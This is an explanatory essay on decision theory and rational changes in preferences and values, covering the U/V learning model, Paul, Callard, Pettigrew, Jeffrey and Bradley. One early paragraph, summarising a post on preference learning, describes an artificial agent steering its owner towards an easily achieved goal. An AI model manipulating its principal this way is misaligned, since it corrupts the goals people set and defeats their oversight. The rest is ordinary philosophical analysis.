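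This matters because different rules lead to opposite conclusions about the same life. Imagine a nun who has been unhappy in her convent for a year but still judges, whenever she thinks about it calmly, that this is how she should live. A rule that goes by feelings implies that she was wrong about her vocation, while one that goes by calm judgement implies that the year has confirmed it, since her conviction survived so much unhappiness. She can't use her values to choose between the rules, because she would first need one of the rules to find out what her values are.

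*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on the same problem in artificial agents, describes preference learning as "not well-grounded" for this reason. Someone has to specify a process that connects facts about the world with facts about preferences. The post adds that processes which look like ordinary learning can let an agent manipulate the result. For example, a machine might be designed to adopt whichever goal its owner names on Friday. If it can influence what the owner says and expects to be judged by how well it achieves the goal, it has a reason to steer the owner towards an easy one. A person could do something similar by choosing friends based on which ambitions they would pick up from them.

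One reply is that all learning starts from assumptions that the learner did not learn, such as the probabilities that anyone assigns to the weather before seeing any. The makers of the first thermometers had a very similar problem. They couldn't check a thermometer against the temperature, because they had no other accurate guide to it. They made progress anyway, by looking for instruments that gave consistent readings and agreed with one another. Perhaps we can also improve V, by trusting the feelings and judgements that tend to agree over time and across moods.

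The reply shows that V need not be arbitrary, but not that agreement is enough to settle what a person values. In the nun's case, her feelings are perfectly consistent, and so are her judgements.

One could also make the agent uncertain about V, with a probability for each possible rule. But it would need another rule to revise those probabilities, and the same question would arise about that rule. At some point the agent has to use a rule it just has. For people, that rule presumably comes from biology and upbringing, so on this model the way we learn our values rests on something we did not learn.

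### Whether there is anything to learn

When we say that someone is learning where a dog is in a flat, we imply that there is a dog. Saying that an agent is learning about U similarly implies that there is a fact about what the agent values, and that its beliefs tend to get closer to that fact.

A cautious supporter can say only that people *reason* as if there were such a fact, which could be useful even if there isn't one. Readers of Conan Doyle can learn a lot about Sherlock Holmes and predict well what he will do in the next story, although he never existed. But some questions about fiction have no answer. Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one book and in his leg in another, and further reading won't settle where it was. Our values may have similar gaps and contradictions.

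The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine suggests that they do. The machine would give its user a lifetime of wonderful experiences, and the user would not know that they were unreal. The idea horrifies some people, while others think it would be silly to refuse. Suppose two people have had the same feelings all their lives, including some horror at the machine. One takes the horror to show that they value contact with reality, while the other explains it away as fear of the unfamiliar. It is hard to think of an experience that would settle which of them is right.

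Supporters can answer that uncertainty of this kind is normal in science. A physicist who uses Bayesian methods to infer the temperature of a gas from the speeds of its molecules will still have a little uncertainty after measuring every molecule, but the temperature is still a meaningful and useful quantity. I don't find the comparison very reassuring, because the uncertainty about the gas is tiny and makes no practical difference, whereas someone considering the experience machine is left uncertain whether to spend the rest of their life in it.

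### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory is inconsistent with a related view, which equates how much someone desires a thing with how strongly they believe it is good.

In the simplest case, joining the band is either good or not. Write J for "Blandine joins the band", G for "it would be good for Blandine to join the band", and D(J) for the strength of her desire to join, on a scale from 0 to 1. The view says that

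D(J) = P(G).

In Jeffrey's model, the desirability of J is an average over only those worlds in which J is true. Learning J, and nothing else, therefore leaves D(J) the same, because it rules out only worlds that the average already ignored. But if the desire stays the same when she learns J, and the desire is always equal to the belief, the belief must stay the same too:

P(G) = P(G | J).

So Blandine must think that whether she joins has no bearing on whether joining is good. This must be true of *every* rational agent at every time, but ordinary learning can easily make it false. Suppose she starts by treating J and G as independent and gives each a probability of one half. Each of the four combinations of their truth and falsity then has a probability of one quarter. A well-informed friend tells her that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three combinations with a probability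 of one third each. G is true in two of the three, so P(G) is 2/3. But G is true in only one of the two combinations in which she joins, so P(G | J) is 1/2, and her desire to join would have to equal both.

The philosopher Huw Price replied in 1989 that we should identify the desire with the conditional belief, so that D(J) = P(G | J). Blandine's desire to join is then 1/2 after the friend's remark, and it stays 1/2 if she learns that she will join. This formula also seems more sensible for making a decision, because when she wonders whether to join, she needs to know how good it would be if she did.

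The U and V model can avoid the problem in the same way. In Pettigrew's version, the agent evaluates an act using its probabilities on the supposition that it performs the act, which is close to what Price recommends. Lewis accepted in 1996 that a conditional version is consistent, but he replied that it amounts to saying that there is something every rational agent necessarily desires, which is different from saying that desires are beliefs. This seems a fair description of the U and V model. Its agent changes its mind about music and physics, but it always wants to do whatever is best according to U, and it did not acquire that desire from evidence.

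### Comparing candidate utility functions

Pettigrew notes that the weighted average also requires the candidate utility functions to measure value on the same scale, which they may not do. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary. This is harmless when an agent has only one function, but the average adds values from several.

In Effie's case, rescaling one of her functions can change whether she should enlist, even though her probabilities stay the same. One function gives soldiering 9 and civilian life 5, and the other gives them 1 and 5. If we multiply the second function by 3, its values become 3 and 15. It still represents the same preferences, but soldiering now averages 6 and civilian life 10, so she should not enlist. If we multiply the first function by 3 instead, soldiering averages 14 and civilian life 10, so she should.

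One could give every candidate the same range, say from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best. This is simple, but it assumes that the stakes are the same whichever candidate is true. Someone who comes to think that animals have moral standing may conclude that far more was at stake in their choices than they had realised, and equal ranges cannot represent this. The values would also depend on which outcomes are available.

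Objectivists about value have an easier answer, since they can say that each hypothesis is partly about the true size of each difference. Those who locate U in the agent's own mind could look for a common unit there, such as intensity of feeling. But they would have to decide in advance that a unit of feeling is worth the same under every hypothesis. That is again a matter for V, and the evidence could not establish it.

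### Improbable values with very high stakes

Even with a common scale, a hypothesis that an agent thinks very unlikely can determine what the agent does. Suppose a donor is deciding where to give their savings and is 0.999 sure that only people matter. If so, giving to a hospice is better by 1 unit. On the other hypothesis, with probability 0.001, the suffering of insects matters too, and there are so many insects that giving to a fund to protect them is better by 10,000 units. The expected advantage of the hospice is 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, and that of the insect fund is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The donor should therefore give everything to the insect fund, despite being almost certain that the hospice is the better choice.

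More evidence may not help much. The donor's decision would change only if the evidence lowered the probability below about one in 10,000. Even then, another hypothesis with a probability of one in 10,000 and stakes of a million would have the same effect. This is like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger's very improbable promise of a huge reward outweighs everything else, except that here the improbable claim is about what the agent values. The agent will be drawn especially to hypotheses on which it cares enormously about something easy to produce.

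Some defenders of the model accept this, and point out that it can be reasonable to act for values other than one's present ones. Suppose one gardener cares only about roses and another only about vegetables, and neither knows which will grow well in their valley. The plant that suits the soil will yield 10 units per plot, and the other will yield 1. Each gardener has one plot and the odds are even, so the rose grower expects 5.5 units of roses from planting roses alone. If they agree beforehand to plant both plots with whatever grows well, the rose grower expects 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the soil favours vegetables, the agreement requires the rose grower to plant vegetables and get nothing, but it was still a good agreement. An agent that doesn't yet know its own values might likewise commit to serving whichever of them proves easiest to satisfy.

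But the gardeners' agreement involves even odds and modest stakes, so it can't show that an agent should give everything to a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001. Defenders can add that their view doesn't require accepting every such deal. If someone asked for all of an agent's resources to create pain, on the grounds that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure, the agent should refuse, because it doesn't believe that pain is good. Critics reply that an agent that maximises expected value must take any bet with a higher expected value than refusing. If it gives even a minute probability to the hypothesis that pain is good, high enough stakes will make it accept the deal. The agent could avoid this by giving such hypotheses zero probability, but it would then need a principled reason to rule them out.

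A more ambitious answer is to make V very sophisticated, such as the conclusions the agent would reach after thinking about ethics for a thousand years. The agent might well reject the bad hypotheses for good reasons along the way. However, V would then contain nearly everything we wanted to understand about how values develop, and the model would add only the instruction to maximise the expected value of the result.

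## The view that values can change for reasons of their own

Some philosophers think that people can rationally acquire values they did not have before, even in a hidden form. On this view, a person can develop a fundamental preference that neither follows from their earlier preferences nor is something they have just learned about themselves.

Anyone who holds this view faces a dilemma. Suppose someone who doesn't care for classical music takes a class to learn to love it. If they do it to relax after work or impress their colleagues, an old value explains the change, and music is only a means to that end. If no old value explains it, it is hard to see what reason they have, since they don't yet feel the value of music. Their new taste then looks like something that merely happened to them.

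### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches them something they could not have learned without it, as eating a durian teaches them what durian tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes their values, as moving to another country might. Having a first child usually transforms a person in both ways.

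This new knowledge makes it hard to calculate whether to have a child. Someone might consider whether their relationship will last and whether money will be short, which gives four possible lives with a child and four without. Each life needs a utility, which people usually find by imagining that life from the inside. Paul thinks a childless person cannot do this for the four lives with a child, and that the feeling of being a parent could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything they do know. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, Paul concludes that a choice based on such projections is not rational, whether the person decides to have a child or to stay childless.

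Paul (2012), in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, argues that decision theory can still handle the choice to have children if people instead ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, however it turns out.

Critics think the ordinary way of deciding can be defended. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) defends the view that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. One could, for instance, ask parents how much they value having children. If 40 per cent of the parents who resemble you put the utility at 2 and the rest put it at 4, Pettigrew would have you use the average, 3.2. Paul replies that you can't learn from such figures how you yourself would respond, and that a choice based on them would not be authentic, because you would not have imagined the life you were choosing. But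 someone who has a child for the sake of discovery, as Paul proposes, hasn't imagined that life either, so her proposal seems to fail the same test.

The missing utility may also make no difference to the decision. The philosophers Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli treat the decision as one in which people weigh several criteria. Suppose a partner's wishes count for 0.4, money for 0.35 and the experience itself for 0.25. If the partner wants a child and money favours neither option, so that its weight is split equally, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before the experience is counted. Staying childless scores 0.175, and would reach only 0.425 even if the experience counted wholly against having a child. Paul and two colleagues answered that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

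All of this concerns ignorance, which a person could have without their values changing. Personal transformation is a separate problem. Someone who used to put their friends first may put their child first after the birth, and knowing in advance exactly how parenthood feels would not settle which ranking to judge by. Paul's distinction also leaves open whether the new ranking is better founded than the old one. Going to war and taking certain drugs are also standard examples of transformative experiences, and a person could want to discover what addiction is like.

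### Coming to value music

Becoming a parent is usually a gradual process. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of the philosopher Agnes Callard's book of the same name, describes how people watch children, imagine having their own and try to learn about it, progressing unevenly. They say "let's go for it" in the middle of this process. Callard uses the point against Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that such a decision spans two personalities with different grounds for choosing, so any choice arbitrarily favours one of them. If the change is gradual, the person in between partly has the new value and can act on it.

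Callard can say this because she thinks valuing something has several components. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, she holds that a person who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as a reason to do things, and feels that these attitudes are warranted. Most people believe opera is valuable without valuing it in this sense. The components can develop at different speeds.

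Callard contrasts two changes in her own life. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, whose cooking always included meat, she gave up vegetarianism because she already valued being a good guest. She knew exactly what she would gain. When she began a doctorate in classics, she could say only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and slowly began to see what was good about the subject. She calls the change of diet self-cultivation and the study of classics aspiration.

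In an interview, Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard gives the example of a student in a music class. The student might say they are there for the value of music, but they presumably don't see that value yet. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces the term "proleptic reason" for the reason an aspirant like this acts on. It is the reason of someone who knows that they appreciate a value poorly and wants to appreciate it better.

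The student may need other inducements along the way, such as the prospect of a good mark. They are still an aspirant because they would give up any inducement that did not help them to appreciate music, whereas a classmate who only wants the mark would give up the music. Callard's account therefore offers a way to tell a rational change from one that is merely caused. In a rational change, the person changes themselves in response to something they dimly see in what they are coming to value, and they keep correcting themselves as they see more. If the student took a pill that made them love music overnight, the decision to take it might be rational, but their love would not be a response to anything they had heard.

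*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, argues that Callard's aspirants respect what they pursue only intellectually and have neither a desire nor a reason to do it. Real music students usually like some music already. But if the student starts with that liking, a defender of fixed ends will say that it explains everything that follows. Callard replies that a weak early liking cannot support the later value in the way that her settled commitment to hospitality supported eating meat. She compares the aspirant's footing to spongy mud, and concedes that a stubborn opponent will ask her to explain the metaphor.

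A harder problem for Callard is that she discusses only changes for the better, and says the contrast between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for these. A cult recruit might sense something important in the leader's teaching, attend every meeting, look up to the senior members, and blame themselves for not yet understanding. The recruit's efforts have the same structure as a student's study of classics. To say that the student is responding to a reason and the recruit is not, Callard has to say that classics is worth valuing and the cult's teaching isn't. That is easy to believe, but her account of proleptic reasons doesn't establish it.

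### Properties that come to matter

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) offer a formal model of a different sort of change. They assume that people prefer one thing to another because of its properties, and that only some of these properties motivate a given person at a given time. After having gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and no longer care whether it tastes rich.

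The set of properties that currently motivate the agent is their motivational state, M. The agent also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same throughout. The agent in state M weakly prefers x to y (likes x at least as much as y) exactly when

{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Their agent ranks sweet and healthy together highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. The agent's choice between two of the cakes varies with what motivates the agent, even though this ranking stays the same.

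| What motivates the agent | Choice between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet |
|---|---|
| Sweetness only | the sweet cake |
| Health only | the healthy cake |
| Sweetness and health | the healthy cake |
| Neither | indifferent |

The model rests on two axioms. Under the first, an agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Under the second, when new properties begin to motivate the agent, the agent's preference between two options that have none of them does not change. Dietrich and List prove that preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all. The theorem assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible for the agent, the state containing only the properties they share is also possible.

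The patient with gallstones need not have learned anything new about food. Dietrich and List (2009) stress in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* that experiences can change preferences without supplying information. A recovering alcoholic, for instance, may stay out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to start motivating him once he is inside. He would not need this precaution if his preferences changed only when he learned new facts.

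Dietrich and List distinguish formal rationality, which is a matter of consistency, from substantive rationality, which also concerns what a person wants. Their two axioms are formal, so a drug that made someone stop caring about health could satisfy both. To criticise the drug's effect, we need a substantive standard. We can add one to the model by restricting how a person may weigh properties, or by specifying which properties ought to motivate them in a given situation. This lets us describe a person who prefers the right thing for the wrong reason. But the standard has to come from outside the model, such as from a theory of self-interest or justice.

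Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, doubts that we know what it is for a property to motivate someone. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee is in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The model would predict the same choice if the colour of the cup were the only motivating property. We could rule this out by defining a motivating property as the agent's reason for the preference, but then we could not use the model to explain what reasons are.

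The fixed weighing relation is also a limitation. Suppose a student ranks any combination of properties that includes a lot of mathematics below having no notable properties. No matter how their attention shifts, they will never prefer a course whose only notable feature is its mathematics to one with no notable features, so the model cannot represent them coming to love the subject. Since the weighing relation is much like a preference, a change of motivation that leaves it fixed may also not be a change in the agent's most fundamental preferences.

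### Deprivation, manipulation and drugs

A girl in a village where the school admits only boys might long to read at seven and no longer care by fifteen. The political theorist Jon Elster compared people who change in this way to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The girl's new preferences are consistent and spare her frustration. In Dietrich and List's terms, literacy has stopped being a property that motivates her, and the change violates neither axiom. Callard can at least say that this was not aspiration, because the girl was not trying to appreciate the value of being unable to read. But a Stoic who trains himself to want very little might call his training aspiration, and he too ends up content without things that others want.

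The two changes differ in what they depended on. The girl would have kept her wish if the school had let her in, but the school's rule has no bearing on whether reading is worthwhile. The Stoic gives up the pursuit of wealth because he thinks it makes people anxious, and he could hold the same view if he were rich. This suggests that a change is rational when it depends on features of the thing valued that the person can recognise and check. A drug fails this test, because one that could make a patient love opera could presumably also make them love a dialling tone. A music class couldn't do that, since a dialling tone has no musical qualities to notice.

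Manipulation is harder to exclude, because a skilful manipulator draws attention to real features. The cult might really offer companionship, and the recruiter keeps people focused on this and away from the drawbacks. Money may have a similar effect without any manipulator. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that people who attend to the payment may lose sight of the good they are doing.

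It might help to ask whether the person would still accept their new values if they knew how they had acquired them. Many victims of manipulation would not, because the method works only while it stays hidden. But the process that changed a person's values can also make them approve of the change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants the drug and wishes he didn't. A stronger drug might remove that wish, and the addict would then approve of his addiction even though he knew its cause.

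A Humean will add that the Stoic objects to anxiety only because he already dislikes it, so his change of heart is an ordinary derived change. That is surely true sometimes, but to deny that it is always true, defenders of rational development must hold that some things are worth caring about whatever a person initially wants, and that people can come to see this by paying attention to them. Most people would agree that the girl has lost sight of something worth having. It is much less clear that there is a similar fact about whether Blandine should have preferred physics to music.

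### Whose values should decide

People who expect their values to change have to make decisions before philosophers settle these questions. Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that as a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike given his values at the time. But he had seen friends who became parents come to value time with their child more than time with their friends, and he thought the same might happen to him.

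The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks the answer is easy: one should maximise expected utility by one's present beliefs and values. This fits the idea that rationality is about finding means to one's ends, since it would be odd to pursue ends one has given up or not yet adopted. It also means that someone who now despises money should be willing to thwart the older self who will want it.

Deferring to the future self can be worse. Pettigrew's character Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that, if she conceives now, will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad to have had them instead of the healthy child she would have had later. Treating this as a good reason not to wait would be monstrous. For Cheragh, who is deciding whether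 to write a novel, deferring gives no answer. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Asking which preferences one would prefer to have does not settle the matter either. Giang, who values only serious things, would like to value frivolity a little more, and could come to do so by spending time with a wittier friend. But his wishes about what to value can change too, and he would then have to decide whether his present or his future wishes should count.

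Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their utilities. For an outcome o,

U(o) = w₁ × u_past(o) + w₂ × u_present(o) + w₃ × u_future(o),

where the weights add up to 1. The person then maximises expected utility as usual, with U in place of their present utilities.

In an example with only a present and a future self, someone now assigns a utility of 4 to adopting a child and 6 to staying childless. Adopting would change these utilities to 9 and 3, while staying childless would leave them the same. If both selves get equal weight, adopting is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 9 = 6.5 and staying childless is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, so they should adopt. The calculation leaves out the future parent's utility of 3 for staying childless, because the person would never hold that value if they stayed childless.

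The decision depends on the weights. If the present self has weight w, adopting is worth 4w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 5w, which is greater than 6 only if w is below 0.6. Pettigrew thinks rationality alone puts few constraints on the weights, and turns to broader considerations about what is reasonable. A past self may deserve some weight if the present one benefits from its sacrifices. Following Parfit, he gives a future self less weight the more weakly memories, beliefs and other mental states connect it to the present self. He also gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones. It is hard to see how the prospective parent could use such considerations to decide whether w should be 0.55 or 0.65.

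Closeness of values is also an imperfect guide to which changes deserve respect. An average weighted by closeness gives little weight to a self whose values a cult has changed, which seems right, but it gives just as little to a self that has changed as much through years of honest reflection. Because the weights depend only on how far the values have moved, the average needs some further principle to account for why they moved.

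The selves' utilities must also be on a common scale, as the candidate utility functions had to be in the U and V model. Here, halving all the future parent's numbers would reverse the decision. A natural remedy is to find something that matters equally to both selves, such as the difference between a healthy day and a day with a migraine, and use it as the unit. This might work for someone who changes in a few respects, but not for someone who changes so thoroughly that we have no reason to think anything matters equally to both selves.

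Past selves are also hard to account for because people remember their old values unreliably. A mother may remember that childbirth was painful without remembering how the pain felt. We could average over several pasts that fit what she remembers, but one reason for counting past selves was to honour the sacrifices they actually made, and merely possible past selves made no sacrifices.

### When attitudes to risk change

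In a 2023 post, *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk*, Pettigrew describes a case that made him give up the view that his method deals with every transformative choice. A patient has one of two ailments, and a doctor must choose a treatment. The utilities are as follows.

| | Ailment 1 (probability ¼) | Ailment 2 (probability ¾) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 |
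| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 |

By expected utility, Treatment 2 wins by 8 to 7.75. But some people care about risk in a way that expected utility does not capture. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents them with a risk function R, which transforms the probability of doing better than the worst case. When there are two possible results, the value of an option is

worst utility + R(probability of the better result) × (best utility − worst utility).

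If R(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious patient might have R(p) = p². Treatment 1 is then worth 7 + 1/16 × 3, or about 7.19, and Treatment 2 is worth 2 + 9/16 × 8, or 6.5, so this patient prefers Treatment 1.

Now suppose the patient is cautious but will become neutral about risk if they receive Treatment 1 and have Ailment 2. If their *utilities* were going to change, Pettigrew could average them one outcome at a time. For instance, if the patient now gave Treatment 1 with Ailment 2 a utility of 7 but would later give it 1, the average with equal weights would be 4. But a risk function can't be averaged this way, because it combines all the possible results of an option into a single value. After Treatment 1, the patient's risk function will be the same as now if they have Ailment 1, but different if they have Ailment 2. So there are two averages of the present and future risk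 functions, and no principled way to choose which of them should evaluate Treatment 1.

Pettigrew tries two other approaches. One, adapted from Pietro Cibinel, is to minimise the complaints that the patient's possible future selves could fairly make. A self has a complaint if it would have chosen the other treatment and would have done better with it. Treatment 1 leads to a complaint of strength 3 if the patient has Ailment 2, and Treatment 2 to a complaint of strength 8 if the patient has Ailment 1. Treatment 1 therefore has the smaller worst complaint, but choosing on that basis is itself extremely cautious and ignores the probabilities. The expected complaint is ¾ × 3 = 2.25 for Treatment 1 and ¼ × 8 = 2 for Treatment 2, so a risk-neutral self favours Treatment 2. A cautious self who applies R(p) = p² to the complaints still favours Treatment 1. The selves' different attitudes to risk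 make them disagree about how to weigh the complaints, just as they made them disagree about the treatments.

The remaining approach is to build the attitude to risk into the utilities and then average those utilities. Suppose a safe option gives 4 or 5 with equal probability. For the cautious patient, the formula that reproduces Buchak's rankings turns the 4 into 6 and the 5 into 2.5. Someone with these utilities would choose the safe option and then hope for the worse result, which a cautious person would not do.

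Pettigrew leaves the problem unsolved. It also arises outside hospitals, when a person chooses for their own future selves. A reader of the post pointed out that becoming a parent and moving to another country are well known for changing people's attitudes to risk.

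## Rules for changing utilities compared with rules for changing probabilities

A rational person's beliefs can change in ways other than updating, and some of the rules that philosophers have proposed for these changes also apply to preferences. Many of the arguments about values so far have used updating as the standard of rational change. On this standard, a change of heart looks suspect because it involves nothing like hearing a forecast and conditionalizing on it.

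### Uncertain evidence

Updating requires the agent to become certain of something. After hearing a forecast of rain, the person planning a picnic gave a probability of 1 to having heard it. Experience is often less definite. Ramsey observed in 1926 that someone can think they have seen or remembered something without being sure, and that this still seems to give them some ground for believing it.

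Richard Jeffrey's best-known example is about a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose someone needs cloth to match their curtains, and thinks a roll is red with probability 0.4 and brown with probability 0.6. Red cloth would match with probability 0.9 and brown cloth with probability 0.2, so the chance of a match is 0.48. The roll seems reddish by candlelight, and their probability for red rises to 0.8.

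They have not learned that the cloth is red, so they cannot conditionalize on that. Jeffrey's rule covers this case. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true, let p be the old probabilities, and let q be the new ones. Then for any proposition B,

q(B) = p(B | A₁)q(A₁) + p(B | A₂)q(A₂) + …

The new chance of a match is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the candle had made the person certain of red, the formula would have given 0.9, as ordinary updating would.

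*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) explains how Bayesian conditioning relates to Jeffrey conditioning. Conditioning on A is correct exactly when the agent's new probability for A is 1 (certainty) and their probabilities *given* A are unchanged (rigidity). Jeffrey conditioning drops certainty and keeps rigidity. For example, a glimpse of a cloth may change someone's opinion about its colour without changing their opinion about how well red cloth would go with the curtains.

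A defender of updating can reply that the person did become certain of how the cloth looked. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), a post on Jeffrey's philosophy, presents this dispute as a dialogue. The defender proposes one candidate after another for the certain observation, down to the activity of the light-sensitive cells in the eye. The character representing Jeffrey answers that people do not perceive those cells directly, and that the signal is noisy at every stage on its way through the brain.

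The defender could still invent a proposition, such as "I had *that* visual experience", and conditionalize on it. But the person had no earlier opinion about how probable that exact experience would be if the cloth were red. We would have to work backwards from the 0.8 to find that probability, so Bayes' rule would describe the change without having been used to calculate it.

Jeffrey's rule is also awkward because the final probabilities can depend on the order of the updates. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for red wool, 0.1 for red cotton, 0.1 for brown wool and 0.4 for brown cotton. Touching the cloth raises the probability of wool from 0.5 to 0.6. Because red cloth is usually wool, this also raises the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.56. If a glance then raises red to 0.6, wool ends at about 0.62. If the glance comes first and the touch second, red ends at about 0.62 and wool at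 0.6.

The order matters because Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability as its input, whatever the agent believed just before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl avoided this by recording how strongly each experience favours one possibility over another. If the touch multiplies the odds of wool by 1.5 and the glance multiplies the odds of red by 1.5, the final probabilities are the same in either order. With both methods, somebody has to supply the number. Jeffrey's rule can be used to calculate what follows from a glimpse that makes red 0.8 probable, but not to judge whether the glimpse should have made red that probable.

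### Changing one's mind without an observation

Jeffrey did not think that his formula was compulsory either. He called his wider view radical probabilism. Demski contrasts it with the doctrine that every rational change of belief is an update, which rests on five assumptions:

- a rational agent can have different beliefs at different times
- at any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability
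- only observations give it reason to change them
- it is certain of an observation once it has made it
- the observation leaves probabilities conditional on it unchanged.

Jeffrey kept only the first two as requirements. A person may change their mind without being able to cite any proposition they have learned.

The third assumption is doubtful because people also change their minds by thinking. Someone who applies a quick test to a very large number might conclude that it is almost certainly prime. An agent who had already drawn every consequence of its beliefs would already have known whether it was prime. Demski finds radical probabilism well motivated mainly because of cases like this, and is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at it without them.

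Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, give a formal account of one such change. They use an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a woman called Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Eighty-five per cent of subjects thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

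Perhaps these subjects took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Suppose one of them then realises that the longer statement implies the shorter one. In the model, the subject still considers the same possibilities, but now counts the shorter statement as true in one more of them. This raises the shorter statement's probability without ruling out any possibilities, whereas updating always works by ruling possibilities out.

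The fifth assumption can fail even when there is an observation. Suppose the roll of cloth might also have been white, and the person learns from a reddish glimpse that it is coloured. Conditionalizing on "it is coloured" would preserve the ratio of red to brown, but the glimpse favoured red. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that rigid updating is the wrong rule when we learn that something is true and also change our views about *how* it is true. He proposes a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule that can adjust both at once. One could reply that the person learned more than that the cloth was coloured, but then we need a proposition that captures the reddish look, which puts us in the same position as the defender in Demski's dialogue.

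If beliefs may change without an observation and without rigidity, the main constraint that Jeffrey's followers keep is that the agent must not be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. A standard Dutch book argument for updating assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will revise its beliefs. It therefore applies to an agent with a predictable rule, and doesn't show that a change nobody could have foreseen is irrational.

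A long series of changes is easier to criticise. Suppose someone's probability for a proposition swings between 0.4 and 0.6 for ever. When it is 0.4, they sell a bookmaker, for 40 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true. When it reaches 0.6, they buy the ticket back for 60 pence. They lose 20 pence in every cycle, so to avoid losing money for ever, their probability must eventually settle down.

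Ordinary updating doesn't guarantee this. Demski's example is an agent who is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and starts with equal confidence in each hypothesis. The coin is in fact fair, so heads and tails will be level infinitely often. Each time, the agent is back at one half for each hypothesis, and the next toss raises its probability for one of them to two thirds. Including a fair coin among the hypotheses would fix this example, but an agent cannot list every way the world might be, so the problem can recur in a form it did not anticipate.

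Settling down is a weak requirement, since someone could settle on a silly opinion. In *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, Lyle Zynda considers the objection that Jeffrey cannot consistently treat probabilities as subjective and also regard some probability judgements as better than others, and thinks Jeffrey can answer it. Defenders of fixed ends raise a similar objection about values when they ask how one set of fundamental preferences could be better than another. If some subjective probability judgements can be better than others, then the subjectivity of preferences isn't enough to show that no preferences are better than others.

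### Bradley's three models

Richard Bradley extended Jeffrey's approach from beliefs to preferences. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, he uses three models to test the claim that economists can explain behaviour with fixed tastes. Each model allows more to change than the one before.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | the agent's information | prior beliefs and fundamental desires |
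| Jeffrey conditioning | information and prior beliefs | fundamental desires |
| Generalized conditioning | information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | none of the three |

One of Bradley's examples shows how the first model works. A guest is choosing a wine to take to dinner, and prefers white if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Suppose white is worth 10 with fish and 4 with meat, and red is worth 5 with fish and 9 with meat. The guest thinks there is a 0.4 chance of fish, so white has an expected value of 6.4 and red 7.4, and the guest prefers red. The guest then phones the hosts and learns that they are serving fish. The guest adopts the preference they already had on that supposition, and takes white.

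For the second model, suppose the line is bad and the guest only thinks they heard "fish". If the probability of fish rises to 0.8, white is worth 8.8 and red 5.8. The guest might also reach 0.8 without telephoning, by reconsidering how seldom these hosts cook meat. Under both models, the value of each wine with each dish stays the same, so the change of preference is derived.

Generalized conditioning also accepts a change in desires as an input. It uses desirabilities, Jeffrey's probability-weighted averages over the ways a proposition could be true. Let v be the old desirabilities and w the new ones. As before, let A₁, A₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true. The new desirability of any proposition X is the sum, over all of these possibilities, of

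[v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X).

The bracketed term is the old value of having X together with Aᵢ, plus the change in the value of Aᵢ itself. The formula then averages these terms using the new probabilities.

For example, someone spends every Thursday evening at either choir or a chess club, depending on which room is free, and the two are equally likely. They used to value a choir evening at 6 and a chess evening at 8. After singing in a moving concert, they value a choir evening at 8 and a chess evening at 6. A friend sometimes comes along, and when the friend comes, the chance that it is a choir night is 0.8.

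| What happens on Thursday | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|
| Choir | 6 | 8 |
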